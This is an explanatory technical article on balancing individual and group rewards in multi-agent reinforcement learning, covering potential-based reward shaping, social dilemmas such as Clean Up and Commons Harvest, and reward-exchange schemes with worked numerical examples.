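# Balancing individual and group rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

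## Agents with their own goals and a shared goal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers apply the method to traffic control, robot teams, electricity markets and automated negotiation. In most of these applications, the agents' interests overlap only partly. For example, two self-driving cars at a crossing have different destinations, but both benefit from avoiding a collision.

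When agents have both their own goals and a shared goal, the designer must choose whether to reward each agent for its own result, the whole group's result, reaching agreement with the others, or some mixture of these. An agent's *own reward* is what it gets from the task for itself, before anyone adds to it or shares it. A *group reward* depends on the results of all agents, usually as their sum or average. A *mixed reward* combines own reward with group reward or with a bonus for agreement.

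### Learning while the others learn

At each step, an agent observes the state of the environment, which includes everything that affects what can happen next, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it as having a number of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. All agents act at once, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on the combination of their actions. In many games, each agent sees only part of the state.

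What an agent tries to maximise is its expected discounted return:

R_i = expected value of [ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

Here r_i(t) is agent i's reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.99, and practically nothing when γ is 0.9. The choice of γ matters for shared resources because the damage from overuse tends to appear late.

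Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a stable environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each outcome. This assumption fails when other agents are also learning, because their behavior changes. For example, if one player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the other learns to play paper. The first player then learns to play scissors, and paper now loses even though the rules have not changed. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity.

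Reward design affects how much the agents' learning disturbs one another. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that the less an agent's reward depends on what the others do, the less their learning disturbs it, though they still alter the shared state. A group reward increases the disturbance because it makes each agent's reward depend more on the others' actions. For example, if one robot walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, and both receive +1, the first robot is rewarded for walking away.

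### Aligned, opposed and mixed interests

In a fully cooperative setting, all agents have the same reward function. In a fully competitive setting, their rewards add up to a constant, so one agent's gain is another's loss. All other settings are mixed-motive. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) reports that 80.6% of the two-player games in one taxonomy are mixed-motive.

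The same environment can fall into any of these classes, depending on the rewards. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather scattered resources and receive a small penalty at every step. If they share one reward, their best plan is to divide the resources to finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it picks up itself, an agent can gain by going first for the resource near its partner, even though gathering all the resources then takes longer.

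A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Any game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that agents may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each option with probability one third. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives an agent more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would give both agents more.

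Social welfare is the sum of all agents' own rewards, unless an author names another measure. In the example, it is 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. The sum does not reflect how rewards are divided among agents. Rewards of 10 and 1 total 11, while rewards of 3 and 3 total only 6, but a fairness measure that multiplies the rewards gives them nearly equal scores of 10 and 9.

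The prisoner's dilemma is an example of a social dilemma, in which each agent can gain by defecting, yet all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds a requirement for Markov games that total welfare must rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating. In a long game, no single action counts as cooperating, so researchers train some policies to cooperate and others to act selfishly. They then plot what an agent earns with each kind of policy against the number of other agents that cooperate, which gives a Schelling diagram.

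Such plots show two separate reasons for defecting, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) call fear and greed in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Fear is the reason when defecting earns more than cooperating because few others cooperate and a cooperator would be exploited. Greed is the reason when defecting earns more because many others cooperate and there is more to exploit. The prisoner's dilemma involves both fear and greed.

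### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two small grid-world video games have become standard tests for reward schemes. In both, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects.

In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up over time, and an agent that leaves the apples to clean the river earns nothing for it. In the seven-agent version that Willis and colleagues used, growth stops once pollution reaches 40%. This is a public goods problem because the agent that cleans gives up reward to do something that benefits all. In one recording of agents trained only on their own rewards, three cleaned at the start, stopped when apples appeared, and resumed only when the apples had run out. After further training with partly shared rewards, one of these agents cleaned full-time, picking no apples and earning only its share of what the others picked.

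In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain in their patch, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The agent that picks an apple gets all of the reward, while the slower regrowth reduces everyone's future rewards, so the incentive to overharvest grows with the size of the group. When Willis and colleagues added selfish learners one at a time, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven quickly ate them all and the total reward collapsed.

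*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast versions of these games, has three maps for Commons Harvest. The Open map is a single field. The Closed map has two rooms, each with one entrance that a single agent can defend. In the Partnership map, each room has two entrances, so two agents must guard it together. The paper's Schelling diagrams show fear in all three maps and greed in Clean Up, where a free-rider does well once enough others are cleaning. In Commons Harvest, Guo, Shi and colleagues found that an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, whereas Willis and colleagues found that defecting earned a higher reward however many others cooperated. This disagreement probably arises because the two teams used different maps and different trained policies to represent cooperation, choices that mean two papers on Commons Harvest may present different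 dilemmas.

### The parts of a mixed reward

Most of the schemes that designers have tried fit one general formula for the training reward of agent i:

training reward = r_i + w_G · G + w_A · A + w_P · P_i

- r_i is the agent's own reward. It ties learning to what the agent itself did, and it keeps the agent's own task in view.
- G is the group reward, which makes an agent's effects on the others count.
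- A is an agreement bonus, a reward paid because agents agree, whatever they agree on. It suits tasks in which a failure to settle is costly to everyone.
- P_i is a process term. It pays for steps along the way, such as making a proposal or finding out what a partner values, because in a long task the outcome itself gives feedback late and rarely.

The weights w_G, w_A and w_P set how much these terms count relative to the agent's own reward. When all three are zero, the agent is purely selfish. As w_G grows, the agent's own reward matters less and the agent approaches a pure team player.

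The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect of the weight w_G if G is the sum of both agents' own rewards and the other terms are left out. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 6w_G and defecting yields 5 + 5w_G, so cooperating is better when w_G exceeds 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5w_G and defecting yields 1 + 2w_G, so cooperating is better when w_G exceeds one third. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other agent does when w_G is above 2. When w_G is between one third and 2, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the game has two stable outcomes without randomising, each with one agent exploiting the other.

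### Three things called consensus

Writers use "consensus" to mean that agents choose the same thing, that they maximise total welfare, or that they agree on a correct answer. To see how these meanings differ, suppose two delivery vehicles each choose between the North road and the South road. North is shorter, but either road jams if both vehicles take it. Each vehicle's choice also counts as its answer to which road is shorter.

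| Choices | Own rewards | Total | Same choice? | Highest total? | Agreed on the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both South | 1 and 1 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Both North | 2 and 2 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One North, one South | 5 and 4 | 9 | No | Yes | No |

If both vehicles take the South road, they reach a wrong consensus, meaning that they all agree on an incorrect answer. If both take the North road, the consensus is correct but yields less than half of the available welfare. The pair does best when the vehicles disagree and take different roads.

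If each vehicle also receives an agreement bonus of 5 when their choices match, the best outcome is no longer stable, because the vehicle alone on the South road can raise its reward from 4 to 2 + 5 = 7 by joining the other. Both jams are now stable. Even when both vehicles take the South road, each gets 6 and would drop to 5 by leaving. The bonus leads the vehicles to agree, but it cuts their total own reward from 9 to 4 on the North road or 2 on the South road.

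In practice, a single label can hide which of these a system optimises. *Dialogue Diplomats* (Bolleddu, 2025), the negotiation paper that uses the phrase "context-aware reward shaping" for balancing individual objectives with consensus, measures consensus through stakeholder satisfaction and Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the road example, the split is Pareto efficient even though the vehicles disagree.

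### What "context" can mean

So far the weights have been constants. A context-aware rule lets the weights, or the reward terms themselves, vary. They can depend on the state of the game, with more weight on the group reward when few apples are left. In a negotiation, they can depend on the phase, and a designer might reward exploring in an early phase and closing a deal in a later one. They can also depend on an agent's partners, for instance if the agent shares reward only with those nearby. Finally, they can change over training, with a process term that is large at first and fades as the agents become competent.

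*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes a fixed rule whose input changes from a rule that itself changes during training, although the word "context" can cover both. An agreement bonus that doubles in the last three rounds of every negotiation is a fixed rule. If the agents can observe the round number, they are playing one unchanging game with a slightly larger state. If the trainer instead cuts the bonus once the agents settle nine negotiations out of ten, the rule itself changes. Such changes can depend on training progress, the current policies, human or AI feedback, and information about other agents.

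Revising the rule gives every agent a second moving target, because the reward for the same behaviour now changes too. In Bahrpeyma's review, how fast a designer can revise a reward without destabilising the learner remains an open question even for a single agent.

### Learning faster, or wanting something else

Reward shaping means changing or adding to the task's reward to guide learning. People do it for two quite different purposes.

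The older purpose of changing the reward is to speed up learning when the designer is content with the task but the agent learns it too slowly. In the classical set-up, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the agent trains on the task reward plus an extra term, and the designer judges it on the task reward alone. The altered task may not be easier to learn, and a solution to it may not solve the original. In a 1998 experiment, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a score given to each state, removes the gain from such loops and leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses "shaping" only for this kind, though others use it for any change to the reward.

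The other purpose is to change which behaviour earns agents the most, which would count as a failure for the first purpose. In a social dilemma, agents that learn their task perfectly still end up in a bad equilibrium, so a hint that preserves the equilibrium doesn't solve the problem. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* connects this approach to interdependence theory, which holds that people act on the given payoffs as transformed by their social preferences. Hughes and colleagues built such a transformation by reducing an agent's reward whenever it earned more, or less, than the others.

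The measure of success depends on the purpose. For the second purpose, researchers usually measure social welfare, which they compute from the agents' own rewards before any mixing. The mixed reward is unsuitable because, if the agents already agree, doubling w_A raises it without changing what they do.

An added reward term can both change agents' incentives and help them learn. Hughes and colleagues argue that their penalty makes defection less profitable and, because it arrives at the moment of defection, long before the shared resource fails, makes the connection easier to learn. But a low group total does not show whether agents need different incentives or help with learning. Willis and colleagues found an example in Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all five, and eating either colour makes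 more of that colour grow. The game looks like a social dilemma, and agents that trained together from the start ate almost nothing but red. Sharing rewards did not raise the total, but the agents did learn to eat green when training began with one player and added the others gradually. Green is the better choice even for a selfish agent, because it later profits from the extra green mushrooms that the others eat. The original incentives were therefore adequate, but the learning algorithm had failed to account for a benefit that came many steps later.

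## Added rewards that preserve or change the equilibria

Whether one agent is learning or many, potential-based shaping prevents failures like that of the simulated cyclist, which rode in circles to collect the added reward. Because this shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, it cannot resolve a social dilemma.

### A bonus that prevents a deal

Suppose two negotiators start with their positions far apart. They need one step to come within range of each other and another to settle. A deal gives each of them a reward of 4 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If they approach and then immediately settle, the deal is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to each at the start.

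The designer worries that the agents will take too long to discover the deal, and adds a reward of 1 for each of them whenever their positions come within range. Settling at once now yields 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But the negotiators can also move apart and approach again, collecting 1 at every second step:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

With the bonus, the best plan is never to settle. A bonus below about 0.84 would keep settling the better plan, but that limit depends on γ. At γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.08, because a higher γ gives future rewards more weight and so makes an endless cycle more valuable.

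### How the additions cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that lack a particular form. That form starts from a potential, Φ, which is a score that the designer gives to each state. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives this amount on top of its ordinary reward:

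F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly, the agent earns something for reaching a state with a higher score and pays it back on leaving. In an episode of three steps, the discounted additions are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. The three steps therefore sum to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and by the same cancellation N steps sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

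The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode has already started there. It can influence where the episode ends, so the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. The added rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀) in every episode from the same start, whatever the agent does, so a policy that was better than another before shaping is still better by the same amount. In a task that never ends, the last term vanishes on its own as γᴺ shrinks towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded.

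For the negotiators, let the potential be 1 within range and 0 both out of range and at the end. Approaching then gives a reward of 0.9, retreating gives −1, and settling gives 4 − 1 = 3. One round of approaching and retreating yields 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, while approaching and settling yields 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6.

| Plan | Task reward alone | With the bonus of 1 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
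| Approach, then settle | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Approach and retreat forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Approach, then stay in range without settling | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that stays in range also gains nothing in the end, because it loses 0.1 at each step there, and these losses gradually cancel the 0.9 it received for approaching.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that adding a potential-based term is the only change that is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Any other added reward makes a worse policy look best in some environment, though it may do no harm in a particular one. For example, when γ is 0.9, the negotiation bonus does harm at 1 but not at 0.5.

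### Every ending needs a potential of zero

It is easy to set the potential of a final state incorrectly. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, omitting the potential of the state before the choice because it is the same for both. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the final state that gives no reward.

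Time limits also create final states. If the trainer stops every episode after 200 steps, the state at step 200 is final for that episode, even if the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the requirement that the potential be zero in final states to these cut-off episodes. Without it, negotiators who are in range when time runs out keep a reward for being there.

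*Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, 2017) lists three ways to ensure that each episode ends in a state with zero potential. A designer who knows the final states in advance can give them a potential of zero. Otherwise, the program can set the potential of whichever state comes last to zero, or add one extra step to a dummy state whose potential is zero.

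### How shaping helps if it adds nothing

Potential-based shaping changes when the agent gets feedback. The ideal potential for the negotiators is the value of each state under the best plan, which is 3.6 out of range and 4 within range. Approaching then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and settling earns 4 − 4 = 0. Retreating earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76, and waiting in range earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. Every mistake now brings an immediate negative reward, so the agent no longer has to work out the mistake's effect from a deal that arrives later.

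Many learning methods keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

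A good potential can still fail if it does not suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which it had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the right one, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks good, and the agent tends to repeat it even if it is a mistake.

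Discounting can also penalize an agent for making progress. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to 11 gives a reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct for badly chosen starting estimates. The correction can also make all final states look too attractive or too unattractive early in training, which matters when the task is to reach a particular one.

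### The same equilibria for several agents

A game with several agents may have no single best policy to preserve, so the guarantee has to concern Nash equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. The proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. Shaping changes the remaining agent's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whichever policy it follows, so its best responses to the others stay the same. This holds for each agent, so the set of equilibria is the same however many agents receive the shaping.

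In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) independently proved the same result and allowed each agent its own potential. A designer could encourage one negotiator to make early offers and the other to ask questions. They also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form changes the equilibria of at least one game. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko later extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time.

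Potentials can depend on actions as well as states. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) uses potentials that depend on what all the agents observe and do. In three simulated tasks with rare rewards, agents trained with this shaping learned faster and received more reward than agents without it. Shaping with action-dependent potentials lowers the value of each action by that action's potential. As Mannion explains, an agent must add the potentials back before comparing actions, or it may choose the wrong one.

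The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better on the safe route.

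Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky route and match in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, but the agents learned to take the safe route rather than to mismatch. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping. The bad potential led them to a worse equilibrium of the original game but did not create a new one.

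Devlin and Kudenko then tried a plain bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatch. This raised the total reward for a mismatch from −10 to 20, compared with 10 for a match, so the agents learned to mismatch.

### Why a social dilemma needs a different game

Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, both agents start in the same state and the game ends after one action, so any potential Φ subtracts Φ(s₀) from the reward for every outcome. If Φ(s₀) is 2, rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 1, −2, 3 and −1. Defecting still earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium whatever the potential.

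Shaping can do more when the game already has a cooperative equilibrium that learners often miss. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 and both players remember the last round. One equilibrium uses a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and otherwise defects. A player that defects once against Pavlov gets 4 and then 1, worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 at γ = 0.9. Cooperating in both rounds is worth more, at 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7.

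Babes and colleagues built a potential from the value of each state under the Pavlov strategy, used it to shape the rewards of one learner, and paired that learner with an unshaped one. In the worst quarter of 1,000 runs, the shaped learner averaged at most 2.25 per round, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped learner in the same position. The median runs were almost identical, at 2.79 and 2.78, so the potential mainly improved the bad runs. This benefit disappeared when the partner learned too slowly. The shaped learner still exploited a partner that always cooperated, learning to defect every time and earning 3.97 per round.

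Even this limited help depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, defecting once against Pavlov earns 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 over two rounds, more than the 5.7 from cooperating in both. Pavlov is then no longer an equilibrium, and a potential built from it would lead the learner towards behaviour that does not last. Babes and colleagues note that players need to remember two rounds to sustain cooperation with this payoff.

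When the game has no cooperative equilibrium, the designer has to change the rewards in a way that alters what is best for each agent. For example, the designer could add a fairness penalty, which subtracts from each agent's reward a share p of the gap between the two agents' rewards. In the one-round game, a lone defector then gets 5 − 5p. When p is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because there is no penalty when both agents get 1, and an agent that switches to cooperating alone drops to −5p.

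Once the designer has changed the game in this way, the theorem no longer guarantees any relation between the new equilibria and the old ones. Some may be worse than any the game had before, as when the agreement bonus in the road example made two traffic jams stable. Potential-based shaping can still be useful because it doesn't change the equilibria of the new game. A designer could use the fairness penalty to make cooperation stable and a potential to help the agents find it.

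### Learning the added reward from rankings

A potential's usefulness is limited by its designer's knowledge of the task. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead learns the shaping reward during training, using a neural network to replace a rare task reward with a reward at every step. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents practise with the network's current reward. In the second, the system takes pairs of recorded 16-step stretches of behaviour and adjusts the network to give a higher total to the stretch that earned more task reward.

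A theorem about order-equivalent rewards justifies replacing the task reward. Two reward functions are order-equivalent if they rank every possible pair of trajectories, meaning complete courses of events, in the same way. Memarian and colleagues had shown that such rewards give a single agent the same best policies when its actions have deterministic outcomes. Abboud and Gal extend this result to several agents by fixing the policies of all agents but one, as Devlin and Kudenko did. The remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, so its best replies are the same under both rewards, and therefore the Nash equilibria are the same.

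The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the state and the agents' actions completely determine what happens next. When chance plays a part, two rewards can rank outcomes in the same order and still favor different actions. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 under the task reward, and 0, 2 and 3 under the learned one. An agent can have the middle outcome for certain or toss a fair coin between the other two. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average under both rewards, so the agent should take it under the task reward, where the middle outcome is worth 1, but not under the learned reward, where the middle outcome is worth 2.

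Other agents can also act randomly, but the proof assumes that their actions are fully determined by what they have seen. It therefore does not cover equilibria in which agents randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. It also requires the two rewards to rank every pair of trajectories the same way, whereas the network learns only an approximate ranking from samples. Potential-based shaping needs none of these assumptions. The theorem is better read as motivation for the design of ARMS than as a guarantee about the agents it trains.

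Abboud and Gal tested the system on a pathfinding task. Agents move around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles in 30% of the cells, and an agent that reaches its goal receives a new one. A route planner marks waypoints for each agent, and every waypoint gives a reward of 0.01. To make the reward rare, the environment delivers the accumulated total every 20 steps. The comparison included agents without shaping and agents with a potential based on distance. The table gives the reward that agents collected in training with one of the two learning algorithms, and the total number of goals the ARMS agents reached in a 256-step test.

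| Agents | Reward without shaping | Reward with distance potential | Reward with ARMS | Goals reached with ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 2.6 |

With 16 agents, ARMS collected 65% more reward than the distance potential and 78% more than no shaping. It had no advantage when the environment rewarded each waypoint immediately. But the agents with these high rewards reached almost no goals. They had learned to step back and forth, collecting a waypoint reward about half the time.

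This resembles the negotiators' cycle but has a different cause. Cycling was the negotiators' best plan under their reward, whereas a pathfinding agent with a clear route would earn more by walking straight to its goal, since it would collect a waypoint at nearly every step. Abboud and Gal attribute the oscillation to a lack of exploration. Early in training the agents often blocked one another, so the recordings contained little except short, repetitive movements. The network learned to rank those movements, the agents repeated the ones it ranked highest, and the next recordings had just as little variety.

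Raising the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 reduced the problem. Goals per test rose to about 9 with 8 agents, 8 with 16 agents and 30 with 32 agents, although results varied widely between runs. On 50 new maps, the 32 agents using ARMS had 45% fewer collisions than agents without shaping and 35% fewer than those with the distance potential. Abboud and Gal give goal counts only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether it reached more goals than the other two methods. The drop in collisions is the clearest evidence in its favour, because the large gains in reward come from the setting in which the agents hardly did the task.

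### What a designer can check

A potential-based term adds the same discounted total to every episode that starts in a given state. A designer can test for this by recording the added reward separately and comparing its discounted total across episodes that began in the same state. If the totals differ, the term rewards some behaviours more than others and may have changed the equilibria.

Most of the terms in a mixed reward fail this test, and they fail it by design:

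- An agreement bonus pays more in episodes that end in agreement, which is its purpose.
- A fairness penalty costs more in episodes with unequal results.
- A shared reward pays an agent more when the others do well, and its effect on the equilibria depends on the size of the share.

Sometimes the designer can use an added reward to guide learning without changing the agents' incentives. For example, a measure of how close the negotiators' positions are can serve as a potential, set to zero once the talks end for any reason. The agents then get early feedback when they move closer, but a deal is worth no more to them than before. This helps when they would benefit from a deal but are slow to find it, and is no use when one of them does better by holding out. A potential might be enough in a game like Externality Mushrooms, where selfish agents missed the green mushrooms that would have served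 them better.

If the added term has to change the incentives, the designer needs to examine the new game directly. For example, they can look for loops, as with the negotiators, and compare the value of repeating the loop with the highest return forever with the value of finishing the task. The comparison has to use the discount factor from training, since a bonus that is harmless at 0.9 can be harmful at 0.99.

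Researchers can also freeze all the trained agents except one and let that one continue learning. If it learns to earn more mixed reward, the group had not reached an equilibrium. Repeating the test with only the agent's own reward shows whether cooperation depends on the added term. If the agent now gains by defecting, cooperation will probably not last once training continues without that term.

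The designer should also measure the task's actual outcome, such as deals signed or goals reached. In the pathfinding experiment, even the original waypoint reward, measured before any shaping, rose while the agents stepped back and forth, and only the number of goals reached revealed the failure.

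## A fixed weight between own and group reward

When the agents' incentives have to change, the simplest method is to give each agent a fixed share of the others' rewards. The designer only has to choose the size of that share. Agents keep defecting if the share is too small, but a large share makes each agent's reward depend mainly on what the others do, so the agent has trouble learning from its own actions.

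### Reward exchange

Willis and colleagues use a scheme called reward exchange. Every agent keeps a share s of its own reward, called the self-interest weight, and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i's mixed reward is then:

R′_i = s · R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of R_j over the other agents)

An agent with s = 1 is selfish. At s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal share of the total reward, so they all have the same team reward. The exchange moves reward between agents without changing the total.

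Other designers mix an agent's own reward with the average over the whole group, using a weight w:

R′_i = (1 − w) · R_i + w × (average of all n rewards)

The two formulas describe the same scheme. The group average includes the agent's own reward, which therefore has a total weight of 1 − w + w/n, while each other agent's reward has a weight of w/n. Setting s = 1 − w + w/n turns one formula into the other. With four agents and w = 0.5, for example, s is 0.625 and each other agent's reward has a weight of 0.125, so the agent's own reward counts five times as much as any other agent's.

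A public goods game shows how much sharing cooperation needs. Four players each have $1, which they can put into a common fund. The fund doubles, and all four players split it equally. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, so its own reward falls by 0.5, while each of the other three gains 0.5. Its mixed reward changes by

s × (−0.5) + (1 − s)/3 × (3 × 0.5) = 0.5 − s

Players therefore contribute when s is below 0.5, whatever the others do. For n players and a fund that multiplies contributions by k, the threshold is k/n. With 40 players and a multiplier of 2, players contribute only if each keeps less than 5% of its own reward.

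Cooperation can also increase in steps as s, the weight on a player's own reward, falls. Willis and colleagues describe a four-player example in which a fund multiplies the first part of each contribution by 2 and the rest by 1.2. Players contribute everything when s is below 0.3, only the first part when s is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing when s is above 0.5.

The game's self-interest level, s\*, is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. A low s\* means that the agents' interests conflict strongly. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, s\* is 0.6, because a lone defector keeps 5s, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation only when s is below 0.6. This is the same threshold as w_G = 2 in the general formula for mixed rewards. In a social dilemma where each act of cooperation raises the total reward, s\* is never below 1/n, because every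 agent maximises the total when s = 1/n.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, calculated s\* for games small enough to solve exactly. In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives 3 to its partner, which makes s\* 0.75. In a larger version, the players form a ring and each cooperator gives 3 to only one neighbour. If every player shares equally with all the others, s\* is 3/(n + 2), so in a ring of ten each player can keep only a quarter of its reward. If each player instead shares only with the neighbour whose choice affects it, it can keep three quarters in a ring of any size. Equal sharing is less efficient here because most of the reward a player gives away goes to players whose choices don't affect it. When every player affects all the others equally, no arrangement improves on equal sharing.

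### Estimating the self-interest level by training

Nobody can calculate s\* for a game like Clean Up, because there are too many possible policies. Willis and colleagues estimated it in 2025 by training agents with less and less self-interest until they cooperated.

The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one player and adding more until the game was full. This produced selfish groups, a deliberately hard starting point. If agents leave a selfish equilibrium once they share enough reward, cooperation probably does not depend on a lucky start. They then continued training while lowering s in nine steps. At the first step, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as another agent's, and at the last the two counted equally. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 moves, and they repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. Each agent had its own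 neural network, so agents could take on different roles.

Willis and colleagues estimated s\* as the largest s whose final total reward was not statistically worse than the best. The table gives the average total reward over the five seeds for values of s near this estimate, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Self-interest weight s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
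| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles when s falls from 0.33 to 0.29, and the differences between seeds shrink because all five groups now keep the apples growing. This puts the estimate of s\* at 0.29 or higher, but below 0.33. In Clean Up, the improvement is more gradual, and the estimate is at least 0.25 and below 0.29. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent's own apple counts 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest and twice as much in Clean Up.

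The estimate for Commons Harvest is firmer than the one for Clean Up. In Clean Up, the result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counts as worse under the cut-off of 0.1 that Willis and colleagues chose. Under the more common cut-off of 0.05, it would not count as worse, and the two estimates would be the same. It is therefore unclear whether Clean Up requires more sharing. Willis and colleagues also note that more seeds or longer training could change the results.

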